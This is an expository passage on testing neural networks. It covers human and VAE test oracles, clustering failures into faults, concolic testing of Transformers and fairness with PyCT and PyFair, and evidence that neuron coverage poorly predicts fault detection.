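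DeepTest, a 2018 tool for testing self-driving cars, adds effects such as rain and fog to pictures of the road. According to Dola and colleagues, it chooses these changes using a greedy search guided by neuron coverage. The road itself is unchanged, so the network's steering angle should stay about the same. The tester needs to set a tolerance for small differences in the angle. With a tolerance of 2 degrees, a network that steers 5 degrees in clear weather passes if it steers 6 degrees in fog and fails if it steers 12.

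The relation may be false for some inputs. Thick fog can hide a bend completely, and a 6 turned upside down is a 9. Testers therefore have to limit each change to a range where they know the answer still holds, much as they have to choose b.

Metamorphic tests check only consistency. A network that always steers straight ahead would pass every fog test, and so would one that makes the same mistake in all weather. Testers still need some labelled inputs to find such errors.

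### Asking people

The most direct solution is to have people label the inputs. Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 people on Mechanical Turk to judge tests from five tools. For each digit dataset, each tool had generated 100 tests, always starting from a 5 and ending with a picture that the network did not label 5. Two people saw each picture and either named the digit or said that there was none.

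| Tool | What it changes | MNIST: recognisable | MNIST: still a 5 | SVHN: recognisable | SVHN: still a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | pixels | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | pixels | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad | the compressed code of an image generator | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | the early layers of an image generator | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% |
| DeepJanus | the curves that form the digit | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% |

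"Still a 5" is the share of recognisable tests that kept their label. Sinvad made convincing house numbers, but people saw a different digit in about nine out of ten of them. If a picture generated from a 5 now shows a 1 and the network answers 1, the network is right and the reported failure is false. Testers therefore need to check both that a test looks natural and that its expected label is still correct.

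The study used only one starting digit, so the percentages might differ for other digits. People also disagreed about which pictures were recognisable. On SVHN, the two assessors agreed on only 68–76% of each tool's tests. Riccio and Tonella left out the other tests, which probably included the most ambiguous pictures.

Testers can reduce the work by labelling only some of the inputs, and *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* describes a branch of research on how to choose them. A simple approach is to run an automated oracle first and have people check only the tests that fail it. They should also check a random sample of the tests that pass, because otherwise nobody will notice the faults that the oracle misses.

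### Filters for unusual inputs

Dola and colleagues tried to automate part of this work with a filter that rejects inputs unlike the training data. Their filter is a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks in which one compresses an input into a short list of numbers and the other reconstructs the input from that list. A VAE trained on digits reconstructs digits well and other images poorly, so the filter rejects inputs with a low reconstruction probability.

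For MNIST, the researchers set the threshold at the value that best separated digits from pictures of clothes. At this threshold, the filter rejected 0.3% of ordinary test digits and accepted 1.42% of the clothes. They then applied such filters to tests from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic for eight networks, four trained on MNIST and four on SVHN. The filters rejected 42% of the tests on average, and all of those from DeepConcolic, which the researchers had run with its global optimisation search from a single seed.

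That result is less damaging than it sounds, because Riccio and Tonella found that the same kind of filter often gave different verdicts from human assessors. On MNIST it accepted only 37% of DLFuzz's tests, although the assessors found all but one recognisable and disagreed about that one. MNIST digits have a perfectly black background, so slight noise makes a picture unusual without making it hard to read. The filter also accepted all 19 MNIST tests that the assessors agreed showed no digit.

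Riccio and Tonella also tested SelfOracle, a second VAE filter, which sets its threshold from the reconstruction errors on the training data alone. They report that the two filters agreed with people 78% of the time on average and call this a good match. However, most of the tests were recognisable, so a filter that accepted everything would have averaged about 88%. The two filters scored lower because they rejected more recognisable tests than unrecognisable ones.

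DeepConcolic was not among the tools in the human study. Its global optimisation changes a few pixels, possibly by large amounts, which could easily cause a VAE to classify a picture as unusual even though people can still read it. The 100% rejection rate is therefore good evidence that DeepConcolic's tests differ from the training data, but only weak evidence that they are meaningless.

Filters have other weaknesses. Dola and colleagues warn that a VAE trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs can assign a higher probability to images of house numbers than to images like those it was trained on. In Riccio and Tonella's study, both filters accepted all of Sinvad's tests for a large photograph classifier, but people agreed with each other on only ten of the tests and rejected four of those. The pictures had realistic small details but made no sense as a whole.

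Dola and colleagues also added the reconstruction probability to DeepXplore's search, so that it looks for likely inputs from the start. This produced 5.6 times as many valid tests on MNIST and 1.6 times as many on SVHN, and cut the average time per valid test from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes. But the same VAE guided the search and determined which tests counted as valid, so the gain might be smaller if people judged validity.

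Later filters assess inputs at more than one level. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes a framework that uses a generative model to assess an input's features and an image-quality measure to assess its pixels. The paper says that such testing can find more meaningful faults but can't guarantee safety.

A strict filter can also remove the tests that matter most. Pictures from a new scanner or taken in unfamiliar weather are unlike the training data too, and the network will still have to classify them. I would therefore use a filter to decide which tests people look at first, not to discard tests without human review.

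### Counting faults

Once testers know which failures are real, they still need to work out how many different problems they have found, because near-copies of one input can all expose the same weakness.

In ordinary software, two failures have the same cause if one change to the code repairs both. A network has no faulty line to change. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, therefore estimate the number of faults by grouping similar failures:

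1. Collect the inputs that the network misclassifies, from both the training and the test data.
2. Describe each one by 512 image features from VGG16, plus its right label and the network's wrong one.
3. Compress these descriptions to fewer dimensions.
4. Run a clustering algorithm that looks for dense groups, and count each group as one fault.

A LeNet-5 trained on MNIST misclassified about 9,300 digits, which formed 85 clusters. Another LeNet-5, trained on SVHN, misclassified only about 3,200 pictures, but these formed 147 clusters. The number of failures is therefore a poor guide to the number of faults.

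The researchers then checked whether the failures in a cluster had a common cause. They retrained a network on its original data plus 85% of one cluster, and tested it on the remaining 15% and on the other clusters. They did this for the ten largest clusters of two CIFAR-10 networks.

| Network | Accuracy on the rest of the cluster | Accuracy on other clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network | 66.6% | 27.7% |
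| ResNet20 | 69.0% | 29.8% |

Before retraining, all these accuracies were zero by definition. The large difference between the columns supports the idea that clusters correspond to separate problems. The gains on other clusters may mean that some problems overlap, but retraining on the original data alone would probably also have corrected some errors by chance, and the table doesn't include that comparison.

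The number of clusters also depends on settings such as the minimum cluster size. Testers can use it to compare how many kinds of failure two suites find, if they cluster both the same way, but it is not an absolute count of a network's faults. The method leaves out failures that fit no cluster, which could include rare and serious ones.

### What retraining repairs

Retraining on failing inputs is the usual repair, and the cluster experiment shows that it can correct the network's answers on similar inputs it has not trained on. The experiment measured results only on inputs that the original network had got wrong, so it doesn't show whether retraining made any correct answers wrong.

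Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, tested for such damage on digits, house numbers, small photographs and satellite images. They generated failing tests in two ways. DeepHunter, a tool guided by coverage, applies random changes such as noise, rotation and blurring. Gradient attacks change the pixels to raise the network's error. The simpler of the two attacks they used computes

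x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the error at x)

so every pixel moves by ε in the harmful direction. The other repeats this step several times.

Retraining on either kind of test lowered accuracy on the original data (p = 0.002). The repairs also did not transfer between the two kinds of failure. Networks retrained on gradient attacks became less accurate on DeepHunter's tests (p = 0.024), and retraining on DeepHunter's tests did not repair the failures that gradient attacks had found.

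An earlier explanation for why retraining on gradient attacks did not repair the failures was that these attacks only change pixel values directly, whereas DeepHunter can also rotate and blur images. Yang and colleagues tested this by limiting DeepHunter to changes in contrast, brightness, noise and individual pixels, and retraining on gradient attacks still did not repair the failures. The p-values show that the losses are unlikely to be due to chance but do not measure their size, so a developer has to measure the loss for each network.

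After retraining, testers should generate new failing inputs with at least two different methods. They should also keep some failures from each cluster out of the retraining data, because a network's success on inputs it has just trained on is very weak evidence that the fault is fixed.

Retraining also depends on the labels discussed above. If developers had added Sinvad's recognisable house numbers to the training data as 5s, about nine in ten of the new labels would have been wrong.

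## Concolic execution of model code, including Transformers

DeepConcolic can test a network only if someone has worked out constraints for each type of layer. Another form of concolic testing runs the model as an ordinary program and collects the conditions that its code checks. In principle, this works for any layer that a programmer can write with numbers, loops and if-statements, including the attention layers of a Transformer, the design behind current language models.

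### Numbers that carry an expression

PyCT is a concolic tester for Python programs. It replaces each input number with an object that holds a concrete value and a symbolic expression (Chen, Hong and Yu, *Concolixir*, 2026). Arithmetic on these objects updates both the value and the expression. At each if-statement, PyCT records the condition in symbolic form. As in ordinary concolic testing, it then reverses recorded conditions one at a time and passes each resulting formula to an SMT solver, a constraint solver that handles arithmetic combined with "and", "or" and "not".

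ReLU suits this method because programmers can write it as an if-statement that checks whether u is positive. Take the three-neuron network from the earlier sections with the seed (0.6, 0.3), and make only the second input value symbolic:

| Neuron | Concrete value | Symbolic expression | Recorded condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 − v | 0.6 − v > 0 |
| 2 | −0.1 | v − 0.4 | v − 0.4 ≤ 0 |
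| 3 | 0.05 | 0.35 − v | 0.35 − v > 0 |

To reverse the branch at neuron 2, PyCT sends the solver two conditions, 0.6 − v > 0 and v − 0.4 > 0. Any v between 0.4 and 0.6 satisfies them. At v = 0.5, the network's label changes from A to B.

DeepConcolic's linear program for the same neuron moved both inputs by 0.06, because it looked for the closest solution. PyCT's solver can return any solution, but it can change only the inputs that the tester made symbolic. DeepConcolic generates tests to increase coverage, while PyCT, as used on classifiers, keeps reversing branches until the label changes.

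Both tools keep earlier conditions from the concrete run, so both can miss solutions on other paths. PyCT is slightly stricter because it also keeps the signs of neurons computed earlier in the same layer, which the linear program leaves free.

### Label changes on the same path

A label can also change without any neuron changing sign. In the example, score A is 0.35 − v as long as all three recorded conditions hold, and score B is always 0.01. The label is therefore B for any v between 0.34 and 0.35, even though the activation pattern is the same as the seed's.

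*Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepCheck, which looks for changes of this kind. DeepCheck translates a ReLU network into an ordinary program, runs it on an image and makes one or two pixels symbolic. It then adds the condition that a different label has the highest score. With one symbolic pixel, every neuron's value on the path has the form a + c·v, where v is the pixel's value, so each condition sets a limit on v. The solver only has to check whether some value lies within all the limits.

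Gopinath and colleagues found that a straightforward concolic run could take a long time to build the conditions for a single path, and that solvers had trouble with the long expressions even when they contained only one variable. DeepCheck therefore keeps the conditions short by maintaining a running list of coefficients for each neuron during the concrete run.

DeepCheck also uses the coefficients to choose which pixels to try first. It multiplies each pixel's coefficient in the winning score by the pixel's value and ranks the pixels by the result. For one picture of a 3, changing a single pixel to black made the network answer 8. The tool found this pixel on its 346th attempt when it went through the image row by row, but the pixel was 21st in the ranking.

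In each of the ten digit images they tried, the researchers found at least one pixel that could be changed to make the network change its label. The number of such pixels ranged from one, for the 2, the 3 and the 6, to 47, for the 7. The network had only 40 neurons after the input layer and an accuracy of 92%, which is poor for MNIST. The results show that the method works, but a test of ten images on one weak network doesn't show how easily better networks can be fooled this way.

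### Attention without libraries

A Transformer processes a sequence of positions, such as the words in a sentence or the rows of an image. In an attention layer, each position combines information from all the positions. The layer computes three lists of numbers for every position, called the query, the key and the value, each by multiplying with weights and adding a bias. The score of position j for position i is

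sᵢⱼ = (query of i · key of j) / √d

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products, and d is the length of a key. A function called softmax turns each position's scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

weight of j for i = e^(sᵢⱼ − mᵢ) / the sum of e^(sᵢₖ − mᵢ) over all positions k

Here mᵢ is the highest score in row i. The layer then uses these weights to average the values of all positions. Multi-head attention does this several times in parallel with different learned weights.

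PyCT cannot follow a normal implementation of model code because the arithmetic usually runs in compiled libraries, which return plain numbers without their symbolic expressions. Chen and colleagues call this loss symbolic downgrading. *Concolic Testing with Profiler* gives the example of a login check that computes a cryptographic hash of a password. The hash is returned as an ordinary string, so the solver has no expression connecting the later comparison to the password.

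One remedy for ordinary programs is to have a language model suggest inputs when the solver fails or coverage stops rising. Chen and colleagues found that this increased mean line coverage by 8.6 to 17.0 percentage points on three groups of Python functions, but they did not try it on neural networks.

*Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead rewrites multi-head attention with Python lists, loops, basic arithmetic and if-statements. The if-statements find the highest score in each row by comparing each score with the highest so far, and PyCT records the result of each comparison as a condition.

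Subtracting the highest score, mᵢ, prevents very large numbers but doesn't affect the attention weights, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. The layer's output therefore changes smoothly when a different score becomes the highest, whereas a ReLU neuron switches from one formula to another. Reversing a branch in the code that finds the highest score is still a reasonable way to look for a label change, because it alters which position receives the most weight. Programmers usually include the subtraction, but a softmax written without it would not have these branches.

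### A run on two numbers

The paper illustrates the method with the input [[2],[1]], which has two positions, each holding one number. The first number is symbolic, so PyCT stores it as the value 2 and the variable v. The attention layer has one head.

Leaving out the division by √2, which doesn't affect the comparisons, the scores are

| Position | Score for position 1 | Score for position 2 |
|---|---|---|
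| 1 | 3v² + 6v + 3 = 27 | 6v + 6 = 18 |
| 2 | 6v + 6 = 18 | 12 |

The search for the highest score in the second row tests whether 12 > 6v + 6. At v = 2 this is false, since 6v + 6 is 18. PyCT negates the outcome and has the solver find a v that satisfies 12 > 6v + 6, which is true for any v below 1. The solver returns v = −3. The model gives [[-3],[1]] a different label than the seed, so PyCT reports a label change.

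The first row's condition, 6v + 6 > 3v² + 6v + 3, contains a square, so a linear program cannot express it. SMT solvers can handle small polynomial conditions like this one, but large conditions can take them very long.

### The fixed exponential

The scores are exact formulas in v, but the softmax weights are not. Python's `math.exp` accepts only ordinary numbers, and a formula with exponentials would be much harder for the solver. Hong and colleagues therefore drop the symbolic expression here and compute the exponential of the concrete value. On the seed, position 2 gives position 1 a weight of 0.986 and itself 0.014. The solver treats these weights as constants, although they depend on v.

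After this step, the formulas can be badly wrong for other inputs. With the example's weights, the attention layer's two outputs are:

| Position | Formula from the seed run | Formula at v = −3 | Actual output at v = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.994v + 4.006 | −4.98 | −5.00 |
| 2 | 2.958v + 4.042 | −4.83 | 7.00 |

The formula for position 1 is still accurate at v = −3, but the one for position 2 gives the wrong sign. At this input, position 2 gives nearly all its weight to itself instead of to position 1.

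Suppose a later ReLU neuron switches on when the second output is above 5. For negative v, the formula gives at most 4.042, so the solver would wrongly rule out that branch, even though v = −3 reaches it. Hong and colleagues call the method an under-approximation for this reason. The table shows that the opposite error can also occur, because the formula allows the second output to be negative.

Neither error can produce a false report, because PyCT runs the original model on every input the solver returns and counts a success only if the label has changed. The fixed exponential can waste solver calls and cause the search to miss label changes, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the model is robust.

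### Which branch to reverse first

A single run records many conditions, and PyCT normally works through them in the order it found them. Hong and colleagues reorder them with SHAP, a method that gives each value in an input a share of the difference between the model's output on that input and its average output on a background dataset.

The method applies SHAP to a hidden neuron by treating the layers after it as a separate model whose inputs are the values of the neuron's layer. The neuron's influence is the average size of its SHAP values over all the outputs, and a branch's influence is the average over the neurons it affects. For example, if a comparison in an attention row affects two outputs with influences of 0.3 and 0.1, its influence is 0.2, so a ReLU branch for a neuron with an influence of 0.25 would come before it. Using a different background dataset for SHAP can change this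 order, but not whether a reported label change is real.

If the tool chooses branches by influence alone, it can end up with formulas it cannot solve in time. In the first version of the experiments, formulas from the last layers often exceeded one gigabyte and could stall the tool. The 2026 revision therefore combines influence with path length, the number of conditions leading up to the branch. The setting α controls the balance, and α = 1 uses path length alone.

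The first version compared influence ordering with PyCT's usual order on three small networks, one trained on MNIST and two on pictures of clothes:

| Network | Pixels that could change | Usual order | Influence ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 678 parameters | up to 8 | 15 of 99 | 39 of 99 |
| One attention layer | 1 | 65 of 100 | 67 of 100 |
| One attention layer | 2 | 1 of 33 | 6 of 31 |
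| Two attention layers | 1 | 11 of 29 | 7 of 29 |

Influence ordering helped most clearly on the network without attention. It did slightly worse on the deepest network, even with a 30-second limit on building each formula. Another variant, which took the smaller formulas from earlier layers first, failed on 21 inputs, compared with 18 for the usual order. These results do not support the abstract's claim of steady progress on deeper networks.

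In the revision, ordering raised the number of successes from 56 to 60 with a limit of 1,800 seconds, and it halved the median time. The gain of four could easily be luck. Even if ordering gained four successes and lost none, a split that one-sided, in either direction, would happen by chance one time in eight. Path length alone also reached 60, so the success counts are no evidence that the SHAP estimates helped. Halving the time is more useful in practice, since a tester could try about twice as many inputs in a day.

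### Results on image classifiers

The same convolutional network also allows a rough comparison with DeepConcolic. With L0 distance, DeepConcolic changed the label for 94 of 100 images in about half a minute each, but it altered the pictures heavily. With L∞ distance, its changes were almost invisible, but only one image changed label. PyCT's 39 successes with at most eight changed pixels fall between these results. Hong and colleagues had set DeepConcolic to raise neuron coverage, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well it would do if it aimed to change labels.

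The revision's main experiment used five CIFAR-10 models and 100 inputs for each. PyCT could change only one input value, such as the amount of red in one pixel, and had 900 seconds per input. It changed the predicted label for 300 of the 500 inputs. Differential evolution, a search method that randomly combines candidate changes and keeps the better ones, did so for 75.

This gap is much too large to be due to chance, but the baseline was weak. Differential evolution uses only the model's outputs, whereas PyCT can read the weights and use SHAP to choose which input value to attack. A gradient attack, which also reads the weights, would have been a fairer baseline.

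Exhaustive search might have been a harder baseline to beat. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. If each can take 255 other levels, there are 783,360 ways to change one value. A tester could try them all within 900 seconds at about 870 pictures a second, which an ordinary graphics card should manage for models this small. Unlike PyCT, this search would also prove that no change to a single value alters the model's prediction if it found none. Concolic testing is more attractive when several values can change at once, because there are soon too many combinations to try. However, the two-pixel results above suggest that those cases are also much harder for PyCT.

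Changing one colour value in one pixel will hardly ever change the right answer, so the generated pictures in this experiment can almost always keep their original labels. However, the researchers counted any change in the model's answer as a success, even if the original answer was wrong. Such a change is not an adversarial example and may correct the answer. Misclassified pictures also tend to lie close to the border between two labels, which probably makes the model's answer easier to change. The share of inputs with a true adversarial example is therefore likely to be lower than 60%, though it is unclear by how much.

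### Individual fairness

A network that decides on loans or job applications may give different answers for two people who differ only in race, age or sex. A tester can check for this without knowing the right decision for either person, so individual fairness is a suitable target for concolic testing, which produces inputs without labels.

An early method from 2018, which Huang, Kroening and colleagues describe in their survey, approximates the network with a decision tree and runs symbolic execution on the tree. PyFair works on the network itself. Huang, Hong and Yu (2025) present it in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* as an extension of PyCT. Let p stand for a person's protected attributes, n for all the others and C for the classifier's decision. An unfairness witness is a pair of valid inputs with p ≠ p′ and

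C(p, n) ≠ C(p′, n)

The simplest search starts from one real person's data, makes the protected attribute symbolic and reverses branches until the decision changes. In the paper's toy network, the output changes from 0 to 1 when the protected attribute changes from 0 to 6 and the other attribute stays at 5.

If this fails for one person, there may still be a witness involving someone else. PyFair therefore also builds a dual network from two copies of the classifier, which share n but receive p and p′ separately. The dual network outputs 1 if the copies disagree and 0 otherwise. The solver can now choose all the attributes, so the search no longer depends on the people in the dataset. However, the dual network has more paths. If a classifier has up to 2⁵⁰ activation patterns, its dual network has up to 2¹⁰⁰.

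The single-person search used up to 1,500 starting inputs for each of 25 classifiers and found witnesses in 23. Fairify, a verifier for the same property, found them in 19 within 1,800 seconds. PyCT succeeded on five models where Fairify failed, and Fairify succeeded on one where PyCT failed. But PyCT had no such time limit. Only 20 of its 23 successes took less than 1,800 seconds, and one took ten hours, so much of its lead may come from the extra time. The dual network, which allowed several protected attributes to change at once, produced witnesses in 15 of 17 models.

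Random sampling can miss such pairs entirely. For four of the classifiers, 100 rounds of 100 sampled inputs showed no discrimination by age, but PyCT found such a pair for each.

The researchers also tested a classifier that earlier methods had retrained to reduce bias. Before retraining, a random change to the protected attribute changed the decision for 9.33% of sampled people. In the three retrained versions, that rate fell to between 1.00% and 2.61%, but PyFair still found a witness in every one. These results are compatible because a single witness cannot show how common discrimination is. Retraining made discrimination rarer but did not remove it.

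PyFair proves that no witness exists if it explores every path of the dual network without finding a disagreement and its formulas match the classifier exactly. To test this, Huang, Hong and Yu took five classifiers and set every weight leading from the age input to zero, so age could not affect their decisions, as is clear from the weights alone. PyFair proved only two of the five fair within the 1,800-second limit, one of them with two seconds left.

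Witnesses also need checking, because the solver may return a person who belongs to two mutually exclusive categories unless the tester encodes which inputs are valid. Both members of a pair share their other attributes, so a network with no witnesses can still discriminate through one of them, such as a postcode that reveals a person's likely race.

### The distance from current language models

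The models in Hong and colleagues' revision are small attention networks with 0.1 million to 15 million parameters, not full image Transformers. Language models with hundreds of billions of parameters are more than ten thousand times as large, and the amount of computation the method needs depends on more than the number of parameters.

Each row of attention scores needs one fewer comparison than the number of scores in it. In a language model, each position has scores only for itself and earlier positions, so a text of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) needs about 500,000 comparisons in each head. With 32 layers of 32 heads, a single pass through the model produces roughly 500 million recorded conditions, and the model makes a pass for every token it generates. Hong and colleagues already had trouble with formulas of over a gigabyte in a network with two attention layers.

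The inputs also differ. The solver can raise or lower a pixel's value, but it would have to choose a token from a long list of possible tokens, because the model looks up a separate set of numbers for each one in a table. Many language models use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, which leaves few branches to reverse outside the attention layers.

A change in a language model's output is also much harder to interpret. If changing one pixel changes an image's label, at least one of the two labels is almost certainly wrong, but if changing one word in a prompt changes the paragraph a language model writes, both versions may be fine. The 2025 survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* lists extending test methods to other tasks and models as an open problem for coverage-guided testing in general. For concolic testing of language models, a tester would first need a property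 as clear as the one PyFair uses, such as requiring the same yes-or-no decision when only an applicant's sex changes.

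## Whether higher coverage means better testing

DeepConcolic and similar tools spend their running time raising coverage. This is worthwhile only if test suites with higher coverage reveal more faults, or faults that other suites miss. No theorem guarantees this for neural networks, so researchers have measured coverage and failures on the same networks to see whether the two rise together.

### The early evidence for coverage

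Coverage rises with the variety of the test inputs. Pei and colleagues found that images of different digits have fewer active neurons in common in LeNet-5 than images of the same digit. One image of each digit should therefore cover more neurons than ten images of a 4.

Coverage also rises when testers add adversarial inputs. *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual experiment. The DeepGauge and surprise coverage researchers measured the coverage of an ordinary test set, generated an equal number of adversarial inputs, and measured the coverage of both sets together. The combined set had higher coverage, and they concluded that their criteria were sensitive to adversarial inputs.

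Searches guided by coverage also found failures, but this is weak evidence that the guidance helped, because DeepXplore found fewer disagreements with its coverage term than without it.

### Larger suites cover more

The usual experiment doesn't control for suite size. Under most criteria, adding tests can't lower coverage, because a covered requirement stays covered. The combined suite had twice as many inputs as the ordinary one, and that alone might explain its higher coverage.

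Chen and colleagues checked this on ResNet-20, a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs, by adding ordinary photographs in one run and adversarial ones in another:

| Test suite | k-multisection coverage |
|---|---|
| 5,000 ordinary photographs | 58.53% |
| The same, plus 5,000 other ordinary photographs | 64.50% |
| The same, plus 5,000 adversarial photographs | 63.83% |

The ordinary photographs raised coverage slightly more than the adversarial ones. The comparison used only one network and one attack, but it shows that a rise in coverage after adding adversarial inputs proves very little.

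### Suites of equal size

In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues compared test suites of the same size. They used nine networks, including digit and photograph classifiers, two steering models for self-driving cars and a speech recogniser. For each network and attack, they built 500 suites of 1,000 inputs, with a random share of adversarial inputs in each suite, and repeated this with suites of 100 and 500 inputs. If coverage measures how well a suite reveals errors, suites with more adversarial inputs should have higher coverage.

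They measured this with Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings. It is 1 if the suites with the most adversarial inputs also have the highest coverage in exactly the same order, −1 if the order is reversed, and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. They called a correlation of at least 0.4 moderate. These are the results for suites of 1,000 inputs:

| Criterion | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation | Cases of 0.4 or more |
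|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage (NC) | −0.86 | 0.34 | 0 of 29 |
| Top-k | −0.98 | 0.53 | 2 of 29 |
| k-multisection | −0.99 | 0.58 | 1 of 29 |
| Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) | −0.67 | 0.79 | 3 of 29 |
| Strong activation | −0.65 | 0.81 | 5 of 29 |
| Surprise, by density | −0.25 | 0.99 | 13 of 29 |
| Surprise, by distance | −0.74 | 0.78 | 5 of 25 |

Neuron coverage (NC) never showed even a moderate positive correlation. For k-multisection coverage, significant negative correlations were more common than positive ones, so a tester who chose the suite with the higher coverage would often have chosen the one with fewer adversarial inputs. The main experiment left out sign-sign coverage because it required too much computation.

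Strong activation coverage did best among the criteria that count neurons, but its result depended on the attack. On ResNet-20, its correlation was 0.72 with the one-step gradient attack and 0.14 with an attack designed to keep the change to the input small. The one-step attack isn't designed to do this, so its inputs tend to lie further from ordinary ones and push more neurons past their upper bounds. Using only the one-step attack would have made the criterion look much better than it is.

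Surprise coverage measured by density is an apparent exception, with moderate or stronger correlations on five of the nine networks, but this result depends on the upper limit that the tester sets on surprise. When Chen and colleagues lowered the limit to exclude the most surprising tenth of the inputs, the correlation for the simple attack fell from 0.91 to 0.08 on LeNet-5 and from 0.71 to −0.86 on ResNet-20. Because there is no guide to setting the limit, the measure is of little use to testers.

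The researchers also built suites from ordinary inputs alone and compared each suite's coverage with the share of inputs that the network misclassified. About 74% of the correlations were not significant, and none was even moderately strong. This is weak evidence against coverage, because the experiment could hardly have found a strong link. One of the networks, VGG-19, misclassified about 35% of its test photographs. Nearly all random suites of 1,000 photographs would have error rates within three percentage points of that figure, which leaves little variation for coverage to predict.

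### Coverage and robustness across networks

Testers also hope that testing a network to high coverage and retraining it on the failures will make it more robust. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested this in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained 25 networks on MNIST or CIFAR-10, used three attacks to generate adversarial examples for each, and retrained each network separately on each of its three sets of examples, which gave them 100 networks including the originals.

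Their main measure of robustness was the CLEVER score, an estimate of how far an input must change before the network's label can change. They compared it with coverage using Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of networks:

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked in opposite ways) / all pairs

The correlations (τ) between NC and the CLEVER score were between −0.16 and −0.29. If there are no ties, the network with the higher NC was the less robust one in 58% of pairs at −0.16 and in 64.5% at −0.29. Only strong activation coverage had a positive correlation with the CLEVER score, and it was weak and appeared only on CIFAR-10.

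Dong and colleagues measured every network's coverage with the same test suite, the original MNIST or CIFAR-10 test set. Their result shows that networks with higher coverage on these tests are not more robust. It doesn't show which of two suites will find more faults in a given network, which is what most testers want to know. The networks also had very different designs, from the small LeNet-1 to a ResNet with 101 layers, and these differences could affect both coverage and robustness.

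For each retrained network, the researchers compared the coverage gained by adding the adversarial examples to the test set with the change in robustness after retraining. They found no correlation for any criterion except top-k coverage, which had a negative correlation on CIFAR-10. Extra coverage therefore did not predict which retraining would help most.

Other researchers reached similar conclusions. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) examined what happens when a search tries to raise NC. According to *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026), it found that raising NC can produce less natural inputs and that NC can even correlate negatively with fault detection. The same review reports that higher coverage did not always go with better network quality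 in studies including one by Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020).

### Why coverage predicts failures so poorly

One likely cause is that a few inputs can reach full coverage under some criteria, such as NC. Dong and colleagues suggest that such criteria may be too weak to distinguish robust networks from fragile ones.

Finer criteria avoid this problem but have another. Li, Ma and colleagues reported in 2019 that adversarial examples occur throughout the space that coverage criteria divide into regions. If 1% of the possible tests in every region fail, a suite of 1,000 tests will find about ten failures whether it reaches ten regions or a thousand. Coverage could still affect how many different faults the suite finds, but a count of failures would not show this.

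The most basic problem is that neurons are not units of logic like the branches of a program. A programmer usually writes a branch to handle a particular case, but a network combines the outputs of many neurons to produce an answer, and the number that serve similar functions depends on training.

In the network that compares the top and bottom halves of a picture, the input (0.8, 0.3) switches on one of the two hidden neurons, so NC is 50%. If we replace that neuron with ten copies, each with a tenth of the original's outgoing weight, the network's output stays exactly the same for every picture, but the same input now covers ten of eleven neurons, or 91%. Programmers could also inflate statement coverage by repeating lines, but they rarely have a reason to. In a trained network, nobody knows how much of the coverage figure comes from neurons that duplicate each other.

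### NLC, a criterion without thresholds

Yuan, Pang and Wang responded in 2023 with a new criterion, Neural Coverage (NLC). They listed eight requirements for a good criterion. For example, it should treat a neuron's output as continuous instead of just "on" or "off", account for how neurons vary together, and work without the tester having to choose any settings.

NLC measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary over the test suite. For one neuron, it uses the variance, the average squared distance of the outputs from their mean. For two neurons, it uses the covariance, which is positive if their outputs tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. For a layer of m neurons,

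NLC = (sum of |covariance of i and j| over all i and j) / m²

where the covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. The figure for the whole network is the sum over its layers.

Here are two suites for the top-and-bottom network, with NLC calculated for the hidden layer only:

| | Suite A | Suite B |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | (0.8, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.7) | (0.55, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.55) |
| Hidden values | (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) | (0.05, 0) and (0, 0.05) |
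| NC | 100% | 100% |
| NLC | 0.0625 | 0.000625 |

NC gives both suites the same score, while NLC gives suite A a score a hundred times higher because suite A's pictures produce more varied values. This is the improvement that Yuan and colleagues wanted. But if the network has the faulty bias from the earlier NC example, it gets the second picture in suite B wrong and both pictures in suite A right, so only suite B reveals the fault. NLC measures the spread of the tests correctly here, but the fault lies where the spread is small.

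### More tests, less coverage

Kim and colleagues argue that NLC is not a coverage criterion at all, because adding tests can lower it. Suppose two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10. The mean is 0 and the variance is

(10² + 10²) / 2 = 100

Two more tests, with outputs of +5 and −5, change it to

(10² + 10² + 5² + 5²) / 4 = 62.5

The larger suite includes every test in the smaller one, and the new tests might reveal a fault, but "coverage" has fallen by more than a third.

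Yuan and colleagues had noticed this and proposed counting a test only if it raises the score. The final score then depends on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, NLC reaches 100 and the other two don't count. If +5 and −5 come first, NLC rises to 25, then to 62.5 once the larger values are added.

To measure how much the order of the tests matters, Kim and colleagues shuffled each test set 20 times and compared the highest and lowest scores. The lowest was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest on three CIFAR-10 networks, and between 7.46% and 10.42% below it on three ImageNet networks. A tester could avoid this variation by always using the same order, but a comparison between two suites would still depend partly on how each was arranged.

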